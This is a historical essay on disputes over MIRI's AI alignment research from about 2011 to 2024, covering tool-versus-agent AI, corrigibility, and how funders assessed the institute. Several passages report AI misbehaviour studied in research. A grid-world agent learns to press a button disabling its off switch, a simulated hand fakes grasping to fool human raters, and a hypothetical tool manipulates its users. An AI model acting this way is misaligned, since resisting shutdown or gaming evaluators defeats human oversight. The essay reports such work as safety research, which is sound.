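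Near the end, Tallinn said he took Karnofsky to believe there was at least a 99% probability that the first general AI would be of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for all three to reach 99%. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% based only on the number of conditions, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence.

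Karnofsky replied that this captured his main intuitions but was not exactly his position. It also left out his strongest reason for doubt, which did not depend on any of Tallinn's three conditions. He thought it most likely that people working with specialised AI would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built a general AI.

Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of general AI within two decades, which Karnofsky found reasonable. Karnofsky thought their remaining disagreement was mostly about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use AI, and hardly about computer science.

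### The review of May 2012

Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained to LessWrong's readers why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. He set out the institute's case as he understood it:

1. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
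2. The machine will probably have a utility function and try to maximise it.
3. People will be unable to stop it.
4. Its utility function therefore has to fit reasonably well with what people want.
5. Without great care it will not fit, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible.
6. Researchers therefore need a theory of Friendliness before anyone builds the machine.

His first objection was that the theory in step 6 could not make such a machine safe enough. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built one, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its Friendliness. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if someone switched it on. The argument might contain a mistake, or the formal definition of safety might be wrong. The programmers might have chosen values with terrible unforeseen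 consequences, or the machine might have a faulty model of the world.

Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, who had made part of this argument on LessWrong. Cryptographers still made mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice, and Dai expected proofs of Friendliness to be harder, without decades to improve them. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small error could be fatal. If a design has ten parts that can fail independently, and each is 80% likely to be right, the whole design has only about an 11% chance of being right. Karnofsky did not make this calculation, and he admitted that he had no tight argument. He relied on the observation that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

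Muehlhauser answered that this objection depended on Karnofsky's next one, about safer kinds of AI, because a poor chance of success is a reason to stop only if something better is available. Karnofsky replied that better approaches might exist that nobody had yet thought of, and that progress in AI might reveal them. Muehlhauser stood by his answer and thought they were talking past each other.

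Yudkowsky gave a more direct answer at the October 2013 meeting. He expected people to check the system throughout its development and to let it act alone only when a calculation showed that more supervision would make the outcome worse. His plan therefore included feedback during development, but Karnofsky's objection still applies to the last step, which nobody could rehearse or reverse.

### Tools and agents

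Karnofsky's second objection was to step 2. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only explains the result to its user. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Nearly all software can run like this, so Karnofsky expected general AI to do so too.

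He thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be trying to achieve anything. Researchers could use it to test a proposed utility function by looking at what it recommended. It might even help them so much with the theory of Friendliness that all earlier work became unnecessary. If so, the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

He had heard three replies and answered each in advance.

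| Reply | Karnofsky's answer |
|---|---|
| General AI will come from a program that rewrites itself, and such a program will be an agent | A tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and produce another tool |
| A tool will have to act in order to collect data | It can work with the data it has and recommend collecting more |
| People racing for power will build agents anyway | Such people would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against them |

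He was most bothered that the institute seemed never to have discussed the idea. The papers its supporters recommended assumed that an AI would be an agent. Omohundro, for instance, had defined an AI as a system with goals.

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong on 12 June 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He first objected that the calculation Karnofsky had sketched went through every possible action, which no program can do for a hard problem. Even for Rubik's Cube, researchers needed about 30 years to show that some positions take at least 20 moves and then to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that planned better than people would have to search selectively and probably invent new methods. Its recommendations would then depend on how it searched as well as on the score.

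He then turned to the explanation. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein would cure cancer, but nobody could check that the protein would fold as predicted. If designers told the program to choose plans that people understood, it would have to account for how its words affected them. A LessWrong reader, Viliam Bur, had imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts certain death, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

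That could happen only if the program chose its messages for their effects, but in Karnofsky's sketch the display is separate from the maximising. This defence works well for a route map, which anyone can read, but less well for a plan so complicated that the program must select what to explain.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's account of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders, all without human approval. One LessWrong reader, a system administrator, described writing programs to answer questions and, once the answers were reliable, giving the programs the power to act on them. This supports Tallinn's worry that tools turn into agents because people find it convenient.

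Yudkowsky answered the charge that the institute had neglected tool AI by pointing out that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, had not proposed it either. He said that other researchers each had a different "obvious" solution, and the institute could not answer every one in advance. He added that a team building a tool would need almost the same specialists as a team building a Friendly agent, since both machines need a model of the world and have to find the user in it.

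Yudkowsky's one concession was that if people could build a powerful tool that never modified itself, its designers could skip the problems of self-modification. He called these problems only one dimension of the work, but MIRI spent much of 2013 on them.

Another reader suggested that the institute settle the matter by trying to prove mathematically that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and submitting the proof to experts. MIRI's results over the next two years, on successors and cooperating programs, did not address that question.

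The two sides came closer when they met in October 2013. By then Karnofsky thought there was a good argument that people might be unable to understand a tool's plans, though he still saw this as one possibility among several. Yudkowsky said an oracle with no goals might be possible but would take about 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI, because a system without goals could not help design itself. This surprised Amodei, who had thought Yudkowsky considered such a system unsafe or incoherent.

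They tested the idea on an example in which someone asks a tool to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria, and the design includes a small AI labelled as something that makes the cure more efficient. Amodei thought people would notice, since the tool could also show them its predictions of what would happen later with and without that part. Yudkowsky replied that the explanation might be too hard to follow and that people would go ahead anyway. He added that blocking one such trick would not help much, because a powerful system has many reasons to gain resources and influence, and each can lead to a different trick.

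Participants in the discussion did identify evidence that would have changed Yudkowsky's mind. He said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people could read an AI's internal workings more easily than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate. Researchers could study it on existing systems, unlike most of the points in dispute.

### The chain of assumptions

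Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required more assumptions than its supporters noticed. It assumed that general AI would arrive in a sudden jump, before specialised programs had changed the world and made the theory obsolete. It also assumed that intelligence and Friendliness were separate properties, which they often were not in existing software. Programmers judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped people. If they built general AI in the same way, acceptable behaviour might be part of what they meant by intelligence.

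Karnofsky put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. In his first objection, he gave a supposedly Friendly machine less than a 10% chance of turning out well. Together, these figures leave less than a 1% chance that the theory would both matter and succeed. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance was worth paying for when the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar did too.

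Tallinn had made the same complaint about Karnofsky's forecast the year before. Both complaints were fair, because any detailed story about future technology depends on many conditions. The two men disagreed about what to do without a reliable forecast. Tallinn wanted people to prepare for every kind of AI that might appear, while Karnofsky thought researchers who knew so little about the problem would probably waste their effort.

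Muehlhauser replied in July 2012 that the institute's mission depended on far fewer conditions than it seemed to. He and Yudkowsky said that a self-improving agent was only one of the designs under consideration, and that working out which approach was best was part of the job.

Karnofsky responded by separating three missions the institute might have: building a Friendly AI itself, developing a theory for others to use, or doing whatever would reduce the risk from AI. His third objection was weakest against the broadest mission, but that mission gave donors no definite product to judge, so they would need much stronger evidence that the organisation was exceptionally good. As evidence, Muehlhauser cited Yudkowsky's writings on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction (which had caught the attention of mathematicians), and the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not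 think they were strong enough evidence.

### The institute's record

The rest of the review was about the organisation. Karnofsky thought it had attracted few impressive endorsements for an organisation making such important claims. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific arguments. It had avoided tests of its ability, such as developing a commercially useful product, and its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational without the achievements to prove it. It spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory. The 2009 theft had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

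He liked many of the people and had a good impression of the new leadership. But he thought that, for the time being, withholding money would do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause put money aside in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later.

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's review and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, "especially re: past organizational competence". In a comment under the review, he listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and no list of the research problems it was working on, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. He wrote that the remedies were in a beginner's guide to running non-profits. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting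 that anyone donate. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that it had never asked them for advice.

Muehlhauser's comment also says that by May 2012 the institute was giving most of its work to remote collaborators so that the staff could concentrate on what only they could do. He had a dozen papers in development and planned to contribute between 5% and 20% of the hours himself. The institute had also hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to write up Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory for an academic journal. Most of these people would not appear on a staff list from that year.

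Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser then disagreed in public about what had caused the past failures. Yudkowsky said the institute had needed money to hire staff and to try things until something worked. Muehlhauser answered that many of the improvements had cost very little, and that what had been missing was "general rationality". Yudkowsky said he had known he could not run the organisation himself, so he had left that to others while he wrote and did a year of research with Marcello Herreshoff. Donations had kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser. After they talked, Muehlhauser wrote that several of Yudkowsky's apparent mistakes now looked harder to foresee.

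After looking into it, Muehlhauser also agreed with Karnofsky that donor-advised funds would probably follow a donor's wishes, a smaller point that he had doubted. In 2013 MIRI turned to doing only research, which removed another cause for complaint. Karnofsky had advised withholding money from MIRI, but Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell, later made grants to it. The dispute over agents was still unresolved, and MIRI's new mathematics was largely about them.

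### The meeting of October 2013

MIRI (2014) names five participants in the meeting of 27 October 2013: Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI, Karnofsky, Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

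The three visitors doubted MIRI's account of how an AI would fail. When Yudkowsky brought up his smiley-face example, Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a machine with such a crude concept of happiness would have failed long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood, because they knew only that the machine had made people happy in the past.

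Yudkowsky expected mistakes about values to last longer than mistakes about facts. A machine with a false belief makes bad predictions, which the rest of the system can notice. If someone changes 10% of its utility function, no prediction fails, and the machine cannot use the other 90% to detect the change. Steinhardt accepted that a machine cannot work out what to value from facts alone. But he thought an AI would form a concept of what people really want, because it would need one to predict them. Yudkowsky thought it would instead form a concept of whatever gets people to agree, including ways of fooling them.

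This disagreement was narrower than the one between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard in 2006. Steinhardt granted that even if the AI had the right concept, the designers would still have to connect it to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky expected this to be the smaller part of the job. He guessed that 10% of the work would be specifying how the machine should arrive at its values, and 90% would be making sure the specification still worked as the machine improved itself. He had set coherent extrapolated volition aside for the moment as too difficult.

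Open Philanthropy's transcript also contains a sign of Yudkowsky's distance from mainstream machine learning. When Steinhardt brought up inverse reinforcement learning, without using that name, Yudkowsky said he had not heard of it as a kind of reinforcement learning. Fourteen months later, MIRI's agenda included inverse reinforcement learning.

Later Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt replied, "No, neural networks are the hottest thing around." Yudkowsky knew about deep belief networks, a recent type, and considered them different from older neural networks because researchers could explain them better. Steinhardt called deep belief networks "new branding". The exchange took place a year after AlexNet. A few remarks in conversation are weak evidence of what someone knows, but these fit the other signs that MIRI paid little attention to deep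 learning.

### Mathematics, strategy and who should do the work

Muehlhauser told the visitors that he had changed his mind in favour of technical research only at the beginning of 2013, and he did not want it to separate completely from work on strategy. He was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had invited mathematicians from the workshops to join.

Karnofsky objected to the timing of the technical work. He agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought it strange to attempt this with pure theory when later researchers could experiment on much better AI. Yudkowsky feared that AI might develop too quickly for such experiments, and doubted that anyone could make an AI that was both safe and very helpful with the philosophical problems.

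According to Steinhardt, the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a system's development it can be added. With less technical work, developers have to design for safety from the start, and someone has to persuade them to do so. The right balance between mathematics and outreach therefore depends partly on how willing AI developers are to listen. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

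They also disagreed about whom to recruit. Karnofsky believed that academics mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems for their importance, and that many would do good work on Friendly AI if someone could interest them in it for any reason. Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things too. He said that computer security experts try to break their own designs, but that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never did. Karnofsky suggested that these people did not take the subject seriously enough to try. Amodei thought it was circular to judge academics by how well they thought about Friendly AI when the value of the field was itself in dispute.

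Steinhardt and Amodei thought MIRI could describe a problem to academics in plain English and let them make it precise. If so, MIRI could have brought in more people sooner by publishing rough descriptions. Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to do 50% to 80% of the work before anyone else could take over, which would mean it needed its own theorists before it could make much use of universities.

There was little evidence either way because so few people had tried. Yudkowsky mentioned only one newcomer who might be acquiring the right skills, Benja Fallenstein, who had spent many weeks on the subject. Muehlhauser said very few people were treating the problem as something like a full-time job, so there was "almost nobody to engage with". Steinhardt advised MIRI not to judge newcomers by the proposals they made in their first 100 hours, since they had not yet had time to learn.

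### The edited record

The people in these debates were sympathetic, and most knew one another. Amodei joined the 2011 phone call, commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 review and attended the 2013 meeting. Other readers of the draft included Alexander Kruel, who interviewed AI researchers about risk, and Jonah Sinick, who later helped MIRI estimate the size of the AI field. Their criticisms are therefore not independent, but they are still good evidence that someone could know MIRI's arguments well, consider catastrophic risks important, and reject its method.

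The published versions probably make the disagreements look tidier than they were. MIRI said that the participants edited and paraphrased the 2013 transcript, partly to protect privacy. Steinhardt wrote the first summary of their disagreements, but Yudkowsky thought it misrepresented him on several points and supplied his own wording. The participants removed a couple of points because they could not agree on how to phrase them, and published the summary only once everyone was satisfied.

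In his 2012 review, Karnofsky used only information that the institute had made public, because GiveWell did not publish private information from charities without their consent. He said that the private arguments he had heard were no clearer than the public ones, but readers could not check this.

Even direct conversation left large misunderstandings. *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (Karnofsky, 2014) summarised another meeting between Karnofsky and MIRI, held on 16 January 2014, more than a year and a half after the review. The transcript, *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), begins with Yudkowsky saying he knew Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk mostly from a conference. Muehlhauser had tried to guess them and apparently been wrong.

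Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) also released a "heavily edited" version of their emails from the following months. In them Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about how much the far future matters. He denied that this was for public relations, and said he had found it hard to express his views in the terms his questioners used.

Steinhardt had noticed a similar problem between MIRI and academics, and *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014) covers why other researchers were hard to engage. Steinhardt suspected that differences in culture and communication were a bigger obstacle than the number of unfamiliar steps in MIRI's argument. He would have begun with badly engineered systems and the growing use of autonomous machines, and asked how to avoid unacceptable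 software errors. Muehlhauser had already drafted a paper along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited by that approach.

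## Assessments since 2015: how the early work was received

The open letter of January 2015 began with ordinary systems that have to work reliably, as Steinhardt had told MIRI to do. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People could agree with that without holding any view about superintelligence, and thousands signed the letter.

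### Machine learning comes in

Russell, Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark of FLI wrote the list of research priorities that went with the letter. They divided the technical work into verification (did the designers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security against tampering, and control (if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?). The problems MIRI worked on fit into this scheme, with the difficulty of trusting a successor under verification and corrigibility under control. But the document also covered unemployment, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars, so MIRI's work was now a small part of a much longer list.

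Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 FLI announced 37 projects that would share about $7 million, four times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole field had spent in 2014. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy's staff attended the review panel's last meeting in late June and contributed $1,186,000, enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. MIRI received one of the grants, but most of the money went to university researchers.

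Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Two of the six, Amodei and Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, and a third, Christiano, had been at MIRI's first workshop. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and uses a cleaning robot as its example.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | Closest earlier idea |
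|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Russell's objective that leaves out things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one | Orseau and Ring's delusion box |
| Scalable oversight | Has to decide what is rubbish without asking about every object | Learning values from limited evidence |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | None that was prominent |
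| Distributional shift | Uses habits from an office on a factory floor | Yudkowsky's story of the tank-spotting network |

Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents. They also proposed experiments, including attaching a delusion box to the simulated worlds researchers already used for reinforcement learning to see which agents would use it. The box had been part of a mathematical argument in 2011. Their paper did not cover Löb's theorem, decision theory or probabilities for unproved mathematics.

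The shutdown problem also moved into machine learning in 2016. Laurent Orseau, by then at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI found that whether an agent learns to avoid frequent interruptions by people depends on its learning rule. The rule in DeepMind's Atari program updates its estimates using the best action available next, whatever the agent actually does, so interruptions do not distort what it learns in the long run. Another common rule, Sarsa, uses the actions the agent actually takes, including forced ones, and needs a small change to prevent this distortion. The result is narrower than what MIRI wanted because it does not cover an agent that understands its off switch and plans around it.

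In 2017 a DeepMind team built a set of tiny grid worlds for testing safety. One contained a button that disabled the agent's off switch, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to press the button.

In the same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Shane Legg, trained agents on people's judgements. A person watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to assign rewards so that the clips people chose had higher totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals it predicts for two clips, the method assumes that a person will choose the first with probability

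exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is about 73%. The agent learned to earn the predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to describe in a formula.

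This was a form of value learning, but unlike Dewey's agent of 2011, the agent pursued only the network's current estimate of the reward. In one task, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Yudkowsky had warned Steinhardt about this kind of failure in 2013. The researchers fixed it in this case by adding lines to the image that made depth easier to judge.

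*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, credits Christiano with most of the public argument for this change of direction. Christiano thought that people might build general AI from existing techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers should try to align that kind of system. The essay criticizes what followed. OpenAI applied human feedback to language models, and its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. Methods developed for safety had made the product much better, and *What just happened?* concludes that the line between alignment research and ordinary AI development has lost most of its meaning. Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to the success of ChatGPT.

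Machine-learning researchers mostly kept the early problems they could reproduce in a small system. They took up value learning, the off-switch problem, and wireheading, which they called "reward hacking". They dropped coherent extrapolated volition and the name "Friendly AI", and left the successor problem and decision theory to MIRI.

### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as executive director, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It instead recommended $500,000 for one year, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Even so, MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest in its history.

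MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) took part in the reviews.

| Work | Subject | Reviewers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that reasons about its own proofs | Two advisers, one academic | Technically impressive |
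| Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two academics | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two academics | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two academics | Not trivial, but unimpressive |
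| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | Dewey and Christiano, after a presentation | None published |

Fallenstein and Kumar had turned part of the successor problem into working code. They took HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software, and added the assumption that *n* infinite sets of an extremely large kind exist. A program using that assumption could approve a successor that assumed *n* − 1 of them, which could approve one that assumed *n* − 2, and so on. But they had not tried the method on a program that updates itself. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like theirs.

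The two advisers thought more highly of the work than of the reason for doing it. One expected real AI systems to judge their own reliability from experience, as people do, and thought they would never run into Löb's obstacle, but still rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, such as the FLI proposals. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research".

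Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparing its total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

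All four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, were among the six who wrote *Concrete Problems*. They knew MIRI's arguments unusually well, and Christiano, who had thought about them longest, was the most optimistic. But they had already committed to a rival approach. The review also barely covers the theorems of 2012 to 2014, because Open Philanthropy avoided older papers, partly to keep Christiano from judging work he might have contributed to.

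MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy could learn little from the low marks, but it had no obvious better way to judge MIRI's progress.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) conceded that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on unbounded delays was very compelling on its own. The first gave a way to keep probabilities consistent with logical relationships, and the second gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. The simplest methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and work on combining them had led to logical induction. He thought the real disagreement was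 over two questions, neither of which a review of individual papers could have settled: how hard it would be to align a very intelligent machine without understanding its reasoning in principle, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI some money, partly because of its own uncertainty and because few people were working on the subject. Its advisers and staff also generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Apart from their complaints about the research, they thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that only one staff member, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

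### Dewey's argument and the grant of 2017

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of the agenda that covered world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in successors. He set out the best case for it that he could find:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
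2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers should therefore first work out how such a system ought to reason and make decisions.

Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would help. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Solomonoff induction, which was close to what MIRI wanted, had not led to any such use. He also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would have taken it up, as they had with corrigibility and value learning. For these reasons he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would help significantly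 if researchers did little else.

He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it was better to train machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano had argued that such a machine would need only a rough idea of what people want. Even with a very rough idea, it would know that its user does not want to die or be manipulated, and it would ask when unsure, so its errors would tend to get corrected.

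Soares replied that he was worried about early design choices that look small but are very hard to undo. His example was the 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He did not expect an advanced AI to need bug-free code or a proof of safety. He thought a failed AI project would most likely just not work, or would be misaligned in a way its developers could see but not repair. He also pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes as people whose basic theory had become useful to engineers. Kaj Sotala offered a closer comparison, the special logics that programmers use to work out how processes running at the same time should share data. These logics help even though they describe only part of the finished program.

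A sharper objection in the same discussion was that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was concrete enough to criticise, and that some of its problems would also arise for MIRI. Someone also pointed out that all four advisers had a background in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had by then also made a grant to OpenAI, where two of the advisers worked, apparently without asking anyone from MIRI's side to review it as thoroughly. Steinhardt said he was fairly critical of deep learning himself and could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano.

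Dewey had a counterexample to his own argument about the lack of advocates. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social barriers. Anna Salamon, by then on MIRI's board, had argued more generally in a discussion of Open Philanthropy's first review that no work in a field without a paradigm reaches the stage where everyone recognises its value. A lack of agreement was therefore weak evidence against any of it, in her view, but the same argument could be used to defend bad research.

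By this time MIRI had published logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues treated the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement proves true. The system sets the prices, and traders, which are efficient computer programs, buy and sell the shares. The system meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

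Suppose the system keeps pricing shares in statements such as "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, and each share pays $1 if its statement is true. If about one in ten is true, a trader who sells these shares receives 30 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average. At 20 cents a share, the trader's total profit would grow without limit, so the system has to bring its prices close to 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, although it is far too slow to use. The system also learns to describe its own prices ever more accurately. The 2012 result on probabilities had shown that this was possible but had given no way to compute it.

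In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives one very positive review of logical induction as a main reason. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

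The review changed Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's quality more than its view of the agenda's relevance. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Such a chance is a good reason to fund an unusual line of work, but it does not contradict Dewey's 10%.

### MIRI's own verdicts

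MIRI had begun to change course before the large grant. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on systems developed from existing machine learning, and from 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a new programme with much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was describing only this later programme, most of which MIRI had kept private, though people sometimes read his statement as a verdict on the mathematics of 2012 to 2014.

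In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, and that they were very unlikely to make enough in time. He announced that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

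The public's response also influenced the decision. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* in March 2023 had reached a large audience, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out about the danger. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when general AI would arrive, and the median was nine years away. The advisers of 2016 had thought agent foundations least likely to help if general AI arrived within 20 years.

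MIRI still believed that the problems it had described were real, but it no longer expected anyone to solve them before someone built smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research, and that evidence to support safety standards would persuade governments and AI companies more than philosophical arguments would.

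### Studies of the field's culture

Outsiders began to study the field in the 2020s. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforced each other. The early history supports this. LessWrong published the research, and many of the researchers and most of the readers who checked their work came from the site. The study does not test the community's claims about AI, which could be right even if the community is close-knit.

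In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found a large body of work on practical problems such as resistance to malicious inputs and making a system's decisions understandable. They objected to treating AI safety as chiefly about extinction, because this could put off people who work on safety for other reasons. Much early alignment work appeared on forums or as technical reports, so a review of mainly peer-reviewed papers will tend to leave it out.

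*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, nine said it had relied too much on abstract arguments, such as Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and eight thought it was too insular. Four said the research itself was too abstract, and two of these cited MIRI's dependence on idealised models of agents.

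These numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, so its critics went largely unanswered.

Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work, saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did much of it, so theory was the best they could do. He added that experiments had become far more useful in the previous three or four years. He is right about experiments on general-purpose models, but the grid worlds and Murphy's game-playing program show that researchers could have tested some of the ideas on a small scale much earlier.

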